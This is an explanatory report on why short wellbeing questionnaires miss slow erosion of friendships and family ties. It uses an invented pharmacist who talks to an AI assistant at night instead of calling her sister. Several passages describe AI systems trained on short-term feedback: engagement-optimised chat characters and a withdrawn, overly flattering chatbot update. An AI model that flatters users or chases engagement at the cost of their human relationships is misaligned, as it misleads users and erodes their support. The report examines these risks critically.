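# Why short wellbeing-rating windows miss the slow erosion of human relationships

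## What does a short wellbeing rating measure, and what does it leave out?

A wellbeing rating is a person's own score of their mood, distress or life satisfaction. Therapists and researchers have collected these ratings for decades, and some researchers now want to use them to judge AI assistants, and perhaps to train them. Most ratings cover a short period, from a single chat reply to the past two weeks. Friendships, family ties and the habit of asking for help change over months or years, so a rating can stay the same or rise while they weaken. This matters more when the ratings are used for an AI assistant than when they are collected on a paper form in a clinic, because developers can train the assistant to raise whatever score they collect.

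In an invented example, Joan, a hospital pharmacist, starts talking to an AI assistant in January after bad shifts. Every Sunday she fills in the WHO-5, a five-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. She scores 44 in January, 56 in March and 60 in June. The assistant answers at midnight, when her sister is asleep, and Joan goes to bed calmer. She rings her sister nine times in January, six times in March and twice in June. By June her sister has mostly stopped ringing her too, though they haven't quarrelled.

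Fewer calls may be no loss. Joan feels better, and perhaps most of those calls were complaints about work that neither sister enjoyed. The worry is that she may have less available support, meaning the people she could turn to and how willing and able they are to help. Her Sunday score contains almost no information about whether she would still ring her sister if something went badly wrong next year, or whether her sister would still drop everything to help.

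### What the questionnaires cover

The official version of the WHO-5, which WHO (2024) published as an open-access form, has five statements about feeling cheerful, feeling calm, feeling active, waking up rested, and having a daily life full of interesting things. The respondent marks how often each was true over the last two weeks, from 0 for "at no time" to 5 for "all of the time". The two weeks are the recall period, the stretch of time a question covers. The five marks add up to at most 25, and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. A score below 50 suggests poor mental wellbeing and is a reason to look further. Joan's score has risen out of that range.

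None of the WHO-5's five statements mentions another person. Sischka, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations*, describe the scale as a measure of hedonic wellbeing, or how good or bad someone feels. A long talk with a sister or with a chatbot could raise all five ratings and produce the same total.

A doctor who suspected depression might instead give Joan the PHQ-9, a questionnaire developed by Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams, Kurt Kroenke and colleagues that also covers the past two weeks. According to *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, the patient rates how often nine problems have bothered her, among them low mood, bad sleep, tiredness and thoughts of self-harm. Each is rated from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and here a high score is bad. Family comes up once,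 in an item about feeling like a failure or having let the family down, which is really about guilt. A last question, which is not scored, covers how hard these problems have made it to work, manage at home or "get along with other people".

The Outcome Rating Scale (ORS) comes closer to Joan's situation. Therapists use it at every session, and the printed form covers the last week, including the day itself. The client marks each of four 10-centimetre lines, as the NHS trust LPFT explains to families in *ORS (Outcome Rating Scale) & CORS (Child Outcome Rating Scale)*. One line is for personal distress and one for overall wellbeing. The other two concern relationships. RHYTTAC's *Outcome Rating Scale (ORS)* describes one as how well the client is getting along in intimate relationships, and the other as satisfaction with work or school and with relationships outside the home. The ORS derives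 from the 45-item Outcome Questionnaire, which has a whole scale for relational functioning, as *Psychometric Properties of the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS)* (2018) notes.

Some wellbeing ratings miss changes in relationships entirely, while the ORS misses only some of them. If Joan and her sister fell out, her mark on the second line would probably drop that week. But they get along well when they speak, which is twice a month, so Joan can honestly put her mark near the happy end. The line is about how things go with the people in her week, and someone who has drifted out of her week hardly affects it. Even when the mark does drop, the total may not show it. If Joan's distress line improves by two centimetres and her relationships line worsens by one, her total out of 40 goes up.

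### Scores that a therapist reads

Psychotherapists have a good deal of experience with frequent ratings. In routine outcome monitoring, the client fills in a short questionnaire at every session or nearly every one. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) defines it as continuing measurement whose results go back to the clinician or the patient, who can then decide whether to change the treatment. More advanced systems use the records of earlier patients to plot how symptoms usually change, and they alert the therapist when a client is doing much worse than expected. Barry Duncan, who helped to develop the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS), likens it to an early warning signal and insists that therapists should not use the forms to pass judgment.

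Therapists need warnings about patients who may get worse. In one study that de Jong and colleagues recount, clinicians identified 3 of 550 patients as likely to get worse, but 40 did. Monitoring patients with questionnaires helps only a little on average, though. The most comprehensive meta-analysis, of 58 studies, found that it improved symptoms by about 0.15 of a standard deviation and modestly reduced dropout. In *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*, McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024) think the practice helps on average, but they concede that many of the studies are weak and that a Cochrane review found too little evidence to support it. They also note that handing out questionnaires does nothing by itself.

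Short wellbeing ratings would appeal to someone building an assistant because the forms are short and produce a number soon after the conversation. They also concern the person's life, unlike a thumbs-up on a reply. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar approach, with opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use these first for evaluation and then, where the measures prove valid, for training.

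The form, however, doesn't come with a therapist to interpret the score. If Joan were in therapy and brought in her score of 60, her therapist might remember that she used to mention her sister every week but hasn't since April, and could ask about it. Monitoring works in large part because of this kind of interpretation. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*, a review of the evidence, ties the benefit to clinicians' ability to understand the feedback and use it in their decisions, supported by training and supervision.

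Sometimes a bad score is best left alone. For a PHQ-9 score between 5 and 9, the PHQ manual proposes "watchful waiting" and repeating the questionnaire later. Before diagnosing a depressive disorder, the clinician must also rule out ordinary bereavement. A widow who scores 9 a month after the funeral may not need anyone to try to lower her score.

Some patients in the studies that McAleavey and colleagues review also admitted to changing their ratings to steer the treatment or manage how they came across. A therapist who knows the client can sometimes allow for this, but the problem remains to some extent even in therapy research. De Jong and colleagues criticize many trials for judging the effect of monitoring by the same questionnaire that therapist and client have been watching, so part of the measured improvement may come from clients learning to attend to that form.

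### Scores that become a reward

In training on human feedback, raters compare a model's responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to make responses like the chosen ones more likely. Since nobody can rate every response, developers usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict the raters' choices.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In the basic version, a reward model gives every reply a number r. The predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the two numbers are equal and about 88% when A's is two points higher. Meta fitted the reward model to the choices of paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The chat model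 then produced new replies, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring replies more frequent.

That number is the reward, the quantity that training pushes an AI system to increase. Its horizon is how far ahead a consequence can occur and still affect the reward. At Meta the horizon was short because the engineers held the conversation so far fixed and optimised only the next reply. To help select training examples, they also used whether real users gave a reply a thumbs-up and whether they continued the conversation within 10 minutes. Before releasing each new version, Meta tested it against the old one for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of its depth. Meta was open about wanting engagement and did not present it as wellbeing. Still, if Joan spent an evening with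 one of these characters instead of phoning her sister, the evening would count as a gain.

OpenAI had trouble with a similar signal in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, for being too flattering. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI's early view was that several changes had combined to produce the flattery. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

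Neither company was training on a wellbeing questionnaire. A longer recall period does not give the reward a longer horizon, although a developer could reasonably hope that Joan's Sunday score would do better than a thumbs-up because it covers two weeks of her life instead of one reply.

### Three kinds of window

"The window" may refer to any of three lengths of time. The recall period is the time a question covers, which is two weeks for the WHO-5. The observation span is the time from the first to the last measurement of the same person. The attribution window, used in training, is the time after an AI response during which developers credit ratings to that response.

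Suppose Joan fills in her Sunday questionnaire for two years, producing 104 scores. The developer trains on all of them but credits each score only to the conversations of the previous seven days. In week 10, Joan has a dreadful day, thinks of ringing her sister, and talks to the assistant instead. The replies are kind, and on Sunday her score is 8 points higher. Training credits the improvement to those replies and makes similar ones more common.

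In week 70 her father falls ill. By now she feels awkward ringing her sister out of the blue with something so heavy, so she doesn't, and her wellbeing score falls to 36. That score counts against the conversations of week 70, however good they were, and doesn't reduce the reward already given to the replies of week 10. The developer has two years of data, but the reward covers only one week at a time, and collecting a third year of Sunday ratings wouldn't extend it.

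| Signal | Recall period | Observation span | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on a reply | That reply | A single moment | That reply |
| Meta's test of a new version | None, since Meta logs behaviour | Seven days | The whole version |
| ORS in therapy | The last week | The length of the treatment | Whatever the therapist judges responsible |
| Joan's WHO-5 | Two weeks | Two years | That week's conversations |

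If each score were credited to a whole year of conversations, the 36 would count against week 10, as it perhaps should. But it would count equally against hundreds of conversations in between, most of which had nothing to do with her sister, and the effect of her father's illness on the score would be mixed in with theirs. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues observe that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the time horizon grows, and that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful.

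One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer on any given evening, but repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of single replies won't capture that delay.

The long observation span is still useful for another purpose. A researcher who plotted Joan's scores over the two years could see the fall in week 70 and ask what led to it. If her father had stayed well, there would have been no fall. Her scores would have climbed to 60 by the first June and could have stayed near there until the end. Because the WHO-5 has no question about who she could call, the plot would look the same whether or not she still had a sister to call.

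## How quickly do friendships and family ties weaken?

Evidence on how fast people drift apart is scarce because researchers have to keep asking the same people about the same friends for years. In one of the most detailed studies, *Managing Relationship Decay*, Roberts and Dunbar (2015) followed teenagers from one large English city for 18 months, starting in their final year of school. Of the 30 who began, 25 finished.

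### Twenty-five school-leavers

Each student listed every living relative they knew of, including in-laws, and every friend or acquaintance they had some personal relationship with. The lists came to 1,291 people, about 52 per student. The students filled in the questionnaire in months 1, 9 and 18, and took their final exams and left school in month 4. Eleven then went to university elsewhere in England, eight went to university in their home city, and six stayed there to work.

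Students rated their closeness to each person on their list from 1 ("someone you never see or hear from") to 10 (a deeply emotional relationship, perhaps with someone to turn to in a crisis). They also named everyone they would go to for help in severe emotional or financial distress, and anyone else whose death would devastate them. Roberts and Dunbar called these people the inner layer. This is the closest the study comes to measuring available support, but it covers only the students' side, since nobody asked the friends whether they would help.

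Closeness to friends fell by about 0.6 points between one questionnaire and the next, or a little over a point in total. Most of the fall came early, an estimated 0.8 points between months 1 and 9 and 0.3 points after that. Of the 142 friends in the inner layer at the start, 69 were still there at the end. Roberts and Dunbar had expected long-standing and inner-layer friendships to weaken less than the rest, but they found no sign of this.

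A fall of 0.8 points over the first eight months averages about 0.05 points every two weeks. A student who rated the same friend every two weeks would nearly always have given the same rating as last time.

By contrast, closeness to relatives rose, essentially all of it before month 9. Of the 145 relatives in the inner layer, 102 stayed there. On average, students rated the relatives who left that layer as close as before. So a student could apparently feel as close to an aunt as ever but no longer think of her as someone to go to in trouble.

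The students who left home grew closer to their families, and so did those who stayed to work. The eight who went to university while living with their parents grew less close. Roberts and Dunbar suggest that living at home may have become annoying once other students had moved out, but this is a guess based on eight people. Still, the result is a reason not to treat frequent contact as a measure of closeness.

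These figures are averages over about 500 relatives. If one student had stopped speaking to her father, the averages would barely have changed, so the study is weak evidence about estrangement.

### Keeping in touch

In month 1, the students had typically been in touch with a friend within the past day. For the same friends, the median gap since the last contact was about 22 days in month 9 and 27 days in month 18. The mean gap rose much further, from 28 days to 129, because some friends had almost completely lost touch. By month 9, more than half of the old friends had gone over two weeks without contact with the student, so a form that asked how the student had got on with people in the past fortnight would have missed them.

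Shared activities declined too. Out of five kinds listed in the questionnaire, from sport to holidays, the average number shared with each friend fell from 2.0 at the start to 1.25 and then 0.97. Part of that drop comes from the wording, because the first questionnaire asked about the past 12 months and the later ones about the past six, which leaves less time for a holiday together.

Friendships lost less closeness when friends kept up contact and shared activities. Roberts and Dunbar report that contact was about three and a half times as strongly linked to closeness for the women as for the men, while shared activities were about twice as strongly linked to closeness for the men. But this compares 12 women with 13 men, all about 18 when the study began, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

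Roberts and Dunbar conclude that active maintenance prevents decline. Their data fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the students had kept ringing the friends they still liked. Testing whether the calls themselves help would require getting people to ring friends they would otherwise have lost touch with.

*The costs of family and friends* (2011), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, compared friends with relatives directly. When contact or shared activities fell, closeness to friends declined more than closeness to relatives. This paper also covers 25 students over 18 months, almost certainly the same 25, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence.

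Joan's sister is family, so this evidence suggests that six months of fewer calls is less worrying than it would be with a friend. If the midnight conversations are also replacing evenings with two old college friends, those friendships are probably in more danger, even after twenty years.

It is hard to say how far these findings apply to someone of Joan's age. The students suddenly lost the place where they saw most of their friends every day, and they had many new people to meet. Going to university was associated with a bigger drop in closeness to old friends, but going *away* to university made no further difference. Students who had made more new friends by month 9 lost more closeness to their old friends and relatives over the following nine months. Roberts and Dunbar attribute this to the time spent with new friends, which leaves less for old ones.

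The researchers expect close friendships to need the same upkeep in other upheavals, such as a divorce or a change of job, but say this needs more research. The decline would probably be slower for a pharmacist in a steady job whose friends also stay put. The study had no comparison group of people whose lives stayed the same, so it can't show how much slower.

### Seven years in the Netherlands

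In *Changes in personal relationships* (2014), the sociologist Gerald Mollenhorst and his colleagues used a Dutch survey to compare people's confidants and practical helpers with those the same people had seven years later. The average number changed only slightly, but the people filling those roles changed a great deal. According to Live Science, about 30% of a typical person's confidants and helpers still had the same role after seven years, and 48% were still in the person's network. That leaves about 18% who had stayed in a different role and 52% who had left the network.

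Utrecht University's *Friendship* puts the same result more starkly, saying that about 70% of friends are replaced within seven years, though it adds that many of them are still in touch. A former soulmate may now be part of a group that goes out on Fridays. The change hardly matters for company on a Friday, but it may matter a good deal to someone who needs to talk in the middle of the night.

At a steady rate, losing 52% in seven years would mean losing about 10% a year, or roughly one person a year for someone with ten confidants and helpers. Half of the school-leavers' inner-layer friends dropped out of that layer in a year and a half, which is much faster, although the two studies define a loss differently. Mollenhorst and colleagues advise caution about network changes measured with a single question. A friend who helps with house moves, for example, may never come up when the question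 is about personal problems.

They also found that many relationships ended for lack of opportunities to meet. People change jobs, move house or leave a sports club, and a friendship can lapse without either person wanting it to. People were more likely to form new relationships in settings where they already met someone they knew. Someone who stops going to choir therefore loses touch with the other singers and loses a likely place to make new friends.

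### How long a replacement takes

Losing a friend matters more because it takes time to make another. According to the University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018), Jeffrey Hall, who studies communication there, surveyed 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months and were looking for friends. Each estimated how many hours they had spent with someone they had met since the move, and rated the relationship as acquaintance, casual friend, friend or close friend. Hall then estimated how many hours together it took for people to begin moving from one stage to the next.

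He also asked 112 first-year students, two weeks into term, about two people they had met since arriving, and asked about the same people again four and seven weeks later. Combining both studies, he estimated that people become casual friends after 40 to 60 hours together, friends after 80 to 100 hours, and close friends after more than 200. Hours spent working together counted for less. Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship* adds that pairs who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in over nine weeks, and that joking and catching up predicted closeness.

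How quickly two friends reach 200 hours together depends on their circumstances. Hall found that some students spent a third of their waking hours in a month with one friend, or about 160 hours. At that rate, they could have reached 200 hours in six weeks. If Joan met a new friend for two hours every week, she would need almost two years.

People spend more time with those they already like, and Hall's participants estimated their own hours, so his figures describe how friendships usually develop and don't guarantee that 200 hours with a given colleague will produce a close friend. The other person must also want the friendship. The school-leavers' experience still fits the faster end of Hall's range. By month 9, they felt as close to their new friends as to their old ones, with average scores of 4.88 and 4.82.

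All of these processes are long compared with the two weeks that a WHO-5 form covers. The last column of the table shows how many two-week recall periods would fit into each. For the Outcome Rating Scale, which covers one week, the number doubles.

| Process | Time scale | Source | Two-week periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to old friends falls by 0.8 points after leaving school | 8 months | Estimate by Roberts and Dunbar | 17 |
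| Half of the friends in the inner layer leave it | 18 months | Roberts and Dunbar | 39 |
| Half of all confidants and helpers leave the network | 7 years | Live Science, on the Dutch survey | 182 |
| An acquaintance becomes a close friend, at two hours a week | About 2 years | Calculated from Hall's hours, University of Kansas | 50 |

The table excludes quarrels because they can end a friendship in an evening. Short intervals between questionnaires don't in themselves prevent researchers from detecting changes in relationships. Hall saw friendships form over seven weeks because he asked about the same two people each time.

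### When a smaller circle is no loss

Losing a tie often isn't a bad thing, although this report has counted it as one so far. In ordinary turnover, people drop friends they have outgrown, and others take over the role. Erosion, in the sense that matters for Joan, means that the support a person could call on shrinks, nothing replaces it, and the person would mind if they noticed.

Among the school-leavers, 43 relatives left the inner layer over the 18 months and 40 others moved into it, so the number of relatives in it barely changed, though many of them were different people. Among friends, 73 left and 42 moved in from the outer layer, a net loss of 31, or a little over one per student, not counting anyone the students had met since leaving school. These new friends were on average as close as the old ones, so some of them probably replaced those who had left. The students did become less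 close to their old friends, but the typical student quite possibly had as many people to turn to at the end as at the start.

Turnover doesn't necessarily make people lonely, either. In *From Familiar Faces to New Spaces*, a study of students starting university, 58% of the social connections they recalled had either ended or begun during the move. Students with more turnover were no lonelier than the others (correlation −0.11, not statistically significant). The study had only 81 students, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also counted lost and new connections together, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who loses friends and makes none.

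Social circles also shrink temporarily. *Romantic relationship formation, maintenance and changes in personal networks* reports that people see fewer friends and other non-relatives after starting a relationship, then see more of them again after two years of dating. A researcher who measured this contact after one year might well have recorded a harmful decline.

For some people, a smaller network may be part of getting better. *Social Network Decay as Potential Recovery from Homelessness* covers 13 people in a housing programme, whose networks shrank from an average of 3.4 people to 2.4 over a year. Participants were in touch with their remaining contacts more often, and a larger share of those contacts were family or partners. The sample is too small to establish that losing the others helped. But a rule that counted every lost contact as damage would have marked most such changes as harm,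 including losses a caseworker might have welcomed.

Social ties do not inevitably decline with age. Compernolle et al. (2025), in *All in the family*, analysed data on 5,269 older Americans and found that the circles with whom they discussed important matters had become larger, more varied and less centred on relatives over time. The researchers therefore urge some caution about claims of a growing crisis of isolation. These are population averages, so some people may still have lost nearly everyone.

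Joan's two calls in June could therefore reflect turnover or erosion. She may have started confiding in a colleague from the night shift, replacing one confidant with another as the Dutch respondents often did. If she has no new confidant, and her sister would now hesitate to help, Joan has lost support that may take her years to rebuild. The record of her calls to her sister would look the same in either case, so someone would have to ask Joan, and preferably her sister too.

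## Why can mood stay level while relationships decline?

The slow pace of the change only partly explains why Joan's Sunday score misses it. If gradually losing friends and family makes people less happy, a long enough run of scores should slope downwards. Research on stress, loneliness, close relationships and psychotherapy suggests several reasons why the scores may stay level. Decades of data support some of these reasons, while others are closer to reasonable guesses.

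### Support as insurance

Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, reviewed studies published up to 1983 to test two models of how support from friends, family and colleagues affects wellbeing. In the buffering model, support improves wellbeing only, or mainly, when a person is under stress, so, like house insurance, it makes little difference on an ordinary day. In the main-effect model, support improves wellbeing whether or not the person is under stress.

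The difference is easy to write down. Let W be wellbeing, S the support a person has, and T the trouble they are in:

W = a + bS − cT + dST

Losing one unit of support then lowers mood by b + dT. If support acts only as a buffer, b is zero, and the loss has no effect on mood in a week without trouble. If support has only a main effect, d is zero, and the loss lowers mood by b every week.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the WHO-5, that b is 1 and d is 5. Losing a unit of support then lowers Joan's wellbeing by 1 point in a calm fortnight and by 16 points in a fortnight when T is 3. Because WHO-5 scores move in steps of four, the loss in the calm fortnight would usually leave her score unchanged.

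Cohen and Wills found evidence for both models, depending on what was measured. Researchers found buffering when they asked people whether someone could give them the kind of help their troubles called for, and a main effect when they measured how well integrated people were in a large social network. *Social support* (2011), a later review, also finds evidence for both after decades of research. In its account of the buffering hypothesis, support is a reserve that has little effect on health when there is little stress.

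Relationships can buffer stress at two points. A person who believes that others will help may find a bad event less threatening. If the event still causes stress, other people can help solve the problem or calm the person down. The first effect depends on belief, so Joan could go on feeling safer as long as she assumes her sister would come, even if her sister no longer would. She might not find out until she rang.

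The main effect of relationships, which doesn't depend on stress, is the difficulty for this explanation. Cohen and Wills suggest that a large network provides regular pleasant experiences and a stable place in the community, so someone who loses those should feel a bit worse even in a quiet week. How much worse may depend on how many people are left. In the mortality studies they discuss, the main difference was between people with almost no contacts and everyone else, though they call this evidence inconclusive. If mood follows the same pattern, going from ten friends to six would barely lower a rating, but losing an only friend would lower it a great deal.

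### Getting used to less

People's feelings about a change also fade as it becomes familiar, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In response shift, the standard people use to rate themselves changes, so the same rating comes to mean something different.

One WHO-5 statement is about having a daily life full of interesting things. In January, Joan might count two weeks as interesting if she had been out with friends twice. By June, a good television series and some long talks with the assistant might be enough, so she could honestly mark the same box both times.

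Asking about loneliness directly doesn't remove the problem. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* defines loneliness as the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one desires. A woman who wants three evenings a week with friends and gets three has no such shortfall. If the number she wants and the number she gets both slowly fall to one, her loneliness score may never change.

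Some people come to want less company, and that may be fine. A researcher would need a good reason to insist that they are worse off. The worry applies to people who would still be glad of company but have stopped expecting it.

There is some evidence that wellbeing ratings and life circumstances can diverge for years. *Objective and subjective psychosocial outcomes in adults with autism spectrum disorder* followed autistic adults for six years. Their subjective wellbeing rose steadily, while their objective functioning stayed flat at first and improved only later. At the start of the study the two correlated at 0.26, so differences in one accounted for about 7% of the variation in the other. But functioning didn't decline in this study, and adaptation is only one of many possible reasons for a weak correlation.

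For friendships, the argument that mood can stay level during a decline depends mostly on how the wellbeing questions work. It also relies on the assumption that people's expectations fall about as fast as their circle of friends shrinks. If expectations fall more slowly, people feel the gap between the friendships they expect and the ones they have.

A researcher could check for a shifted standard by asking Joan in June to rate January again. If she gave her friendships a 6 out of 10 in January but now thinks they deserved an 8, her standard has probably dropped, although she may be remembering January too fondly. A shifted standard has less effect on answers about particular people. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, the usual questionnaire in this field, has items on whether the person lacks a trusted confidant. Someone who has got used to having no confidant might still rate her friendships highly,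 but she is less likely to report having a confidant.

### Loneliness that no longer prompts a call

The psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues saw loneliness as a useful warning. *Away from the herd* likens it to hunger: it gets people to reconnect with others, as hunger gets them to eat. On this account, feeling lonely at midnight in March might have led Joan to ring her sister the next day. If a conversation with the assistant takes the feeling away, she has one less reason to call.

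The relief that raises Joan's score also keeps her from picking up the phone, so the better the assistant is at comforting her, the fewer calls she makes. By contrast, the buffer and the shifted standard in the earlier explanations only hide a decline that has some other cause.

Loneliness can ease without anyone else being present. *Experience of loneliness on well-being among young individuals* describes an experiment by Poerio and colleagues in which lonely people felt more connected after daydreaming about socialising with someone close to them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites short experiments in which chatbots also eased loneliness.

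None of this shows that people reach out less once their loneliness eases, and the theory itself gives a reason to doubt it. *This too shall pass?* points out that loneliness produces opposing motives: to restore the missing relationships or find a substitute for them, and to avoid people, since approaching the wrong ones can be dangerous. According to *Away from the herd*, when loneliness becomes chronic, company may start to seem threatening and people withdraw further.

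So the effect of comfort may depend on who receives it. Joan in March is newly and mildly lonely, and would probably have rung her sister, whom she likes. A man who has been lonely for ten years and dreads phone calls won't ring anyone, and a calming conversation might make a call easier for him. Smith and colleagues quote a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who had begun doing things they were once afraid to do.

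The theory also implies that a mood questionnaire should register loneliness if nothing relieves it. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* summarises a version in which loneliness increases depressive symptoms, among other changes, and the PHQ-9 measures those symptoms. A lonely person's mood score therefore stays level only while something relieves the loneliness, and an assistant available every night could do that for a long time.

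### The friend nobody asks

Joan's questionnaire covers, at best, Joan's view of the relationship. Her sister may have taken the missing calls to mean that Joan was busy or had had enough of her. She may also have enjoyed the quieter evenings. Nobody asked her, so whether she would still help Joan is unknown.

Two people can drift apart this way without either of them wanting to. Suppose each sister makes nine-tenths as many calls each month as the other made the month before. If both start at nine calls a month, each will make about five after six months and two or three after a year. Joan would need only a small reason to ring less at first. These numbers are made up, and real sisters may behave differently. A sister who worried about the silence would ring more often, and the decline would stop.

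Smith and colleagues, who study close relationships at UCLA, describe what might be missing when a chatbot replaces a friend. They use a standard definition of a close relationship, in which two people influence each other strongly, often, in many ways and over a long time. Chatbots do well on frequency, and some users keep one for years. The influence is mostly one-way, though, because the user can change what the chatbot writes but can't do much for it.

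| What close relationships provide | What a chatbot can offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Replies that make the user feel understood and cared for | Being chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise |
| Emotional support | Sympathy and encouragement at any hour | Touch and physical presence |
| Advice | Wide knowledge, and advice that users rate as helpful | Reliability, since some of the information is false |
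| Practical help | Almost nothing | Someone to collect relatives from the airport or bring food during an illness |
| The chance to help | Very little | A partner with needs of their own |
| Personal growth | Room to explore interests and identities without judgment | Novelty that lasts, and the surprises of another person |

A rating of Joan's last two weeks would probably reflect the first two rows. Practical help would affect it only if she needed some during that time.

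However, the table may make chatbots look worse than they are. Cohen and Wills argue that support has to match the trouble, so company helps most after a loss of company, and money helps with money problems. They expected advice and reassurance, which are what chatbots are best at, to help with a much wider range of troubles. When Joan's father falls ill, the assistant can give her real support by explaining his diagnosis and calming her at two in the morning, but it can't sit with him while she works a shift.

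The chance to help someone is an easily overlooked benefit of relationships. Smith and colleagues cite research in which giving support also benefits the giver, with lower mortality among people who provide it. Joan loses some of that benefit if her confidant never needs anything. Her sister loses too, because she can no longer count on Joan to listen when her own marriage or job goes wrong. Even a perfect measure of Joan's wellbeing would leave out her sister's loss.

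Friends also introduce people to their other friends. A chatbot has no friends to introduce, as Smith and colleagues note, so an evening spent talking to one doesn't lead to an invitation to someone's birthday.

Their analysis relies on theory and on small studies, many of which recruited people who already used companion chatbots. They write that no one has yet documented how long-term use affects a person's human relationships. Some of the shortcomings they list will also become outdated. They expected chatbots' poor memory, for example, to improve soon. The lack of data on the friend's side is harder to fix with better technology, because a researcher would have to contact the friend.

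### Mood improves first

Psychotherapy offers the most direct evidence that wellbeing and relationships change at different speeds. In *A phase model of psychotherapy outcome* (1993), Kenneth Howard and colleagues proposed that patients who improve feel better first, then their symptoms ease, and then they function better in their lives. A large sample of patients rated their wellbeing, symptoms and life functioning before therapy and, where possible, after sessions 2, 4 and 17.

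The averages improved in the predicted order, first wellbeing, then symptoms, then functioning. Howard and colleagues then marked each patient as improved or not improved on each measure and cross-tabulated the results. If wellbeing has to improve first, few patients should show reduced symptoms without improved wellbeing, and the tables fitted that pattern. Similarly, few patients showed improved functioning without reduced symptoms. These results support the predicted order, but they can't establish that the earlier improvements caused the later ones.

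A year later, *Clinically Relevant Outcome Research in Individual Psychotherapy* (Howard, Orlinsky and Lueger, 1994) gave rough durations for the phases. The despair that brings many patients to therapy usually lifts within a few sessions. Treating symptoms takes three or four months, or about 16 sessions. Changing long-standing patterns, such as repeated trouble in relationships, can take many months or years, and many patients stop therapy before they get that far.

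According to this paper, encouragement, sympathetic listening, medication or a holiday can bring about the first phase. An AI assistant can supply as much encouragement and sympathetic listening as a person wants. The early rise in Joan's score from 44 to 56 is about what a good holiday might have produced, and it is weak evidence about whether anything else in her life has changed.

Later tests mostly found the same differences in speed. Sembill and colleagues (2019), in *The Phase Model of Psychotherapy Outcome*, studied 351 outpatients whose treatment averaged 52 sessions. Wellbeing changed fastest and interpersonal functioning slowest. Wellbeing followed the logarithm of the number of sessions, so each doubling brought the same gain. Interpersonal functioning tended to improve by about the same amount each session.

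Those two shapes differ greatly early on. If both held exactly from session 1 to session 52, a patient at session 7 would have made about 49% of the eventual gain in wellbeing (ln 7 ÷ ln 52) but only about 12% of the gain in interpersonal functioning (6 ÷ 51). Someone who judged the treatment then by wellbeing alone would think it was about half finished.

But the order doesn't hold for everyone. In *Multidimensional Patterns of Change in Outpatient Psychotherapy*, Stulz and Lutz (2007) sorted 1,128 American outpatients by how they changed and found three groups, only one of which fitted the phase model. The type of treatment may also matter. *The relationship between depressive symptoms, general psychopathology, and well‐being* suggests that treatments aimed at symptoms mainly relieve symptoms, and that wellbeing might respond more to therapies that target it.

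These patients were all in treatment to get better, whereas Joan's friendships are getting worse. Swift, Callahan and colleagues (2010) studied deterioration in *Applications of the psychotherapy phase model to clinically significant deterioration*. Of 135 clients at a training clinic, 38 deteriorated, and their symptoms worsened before their functioning or wellbeing did. They also followed 914 undergraduates weekly for a semester. Among the 158 students who deteriorated, symptoms worsened first, then functioning, then wellbeing.

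That result is the most relevant in this literature for Joan, since it means that felt wellbeing can be the last thing to drop when a person's life is getting worse. It needs careful interpretation, because functioning covers much more than friendship and the clinic sample didn't separate the decline in functioning from the decline in wellbeing. *From Resource Activation to Utilization* (Töpfer, Wester and Wilz, 2026) counts the study as partial support for the phase model, since the loss of wellbeing did not consistently come first. That inconsistency is a problem for anyone relying on wellbeing ratings as an early warning.

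### Won't repeated ratings catch it in the end?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that if losing friends makes people unhappy, their ratings should eventually fall. If the ratings never fall, the sceptic might add, perhaps the loss didn't matter much.

There is good evidence that mood does fall when relationships decline. The main effect that Cohen and Wills found implies that a shrinking network lowers mood somewhat even in ordinary weeks. Unrelieved loneliness leads to depressive symptoms. Among the undergraduates whom Swift and colleagues followed, wellbeing fell last but still within the same semester, so the delay was a matter of weeks.

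Algorithms that use repeated ratings are also better than clinicians at spotting decline. In the therapy study whose clinicians missed nearly all the clients who got worse, algorithms identified 85% of them, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. But getting worse in such studies usually means scoring worse on the same sort of questionnaire that the algorithm uses. An algorithm can predict later scores from earlier ones without detecting a loss that the questionnaire doesn't ask about.

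The sceptic is most likely to be right when someone loses company that was part of an ordinary week, has almost nobody left, and has nothing else to relieve the loneliness. A retired man whose only friend moves away, and who has no chatbot, will probably score lower within a month or two. Joan has a job, colleagues and a chatbot to talk to every night, so her scores may not fall until something goes badly wrong.

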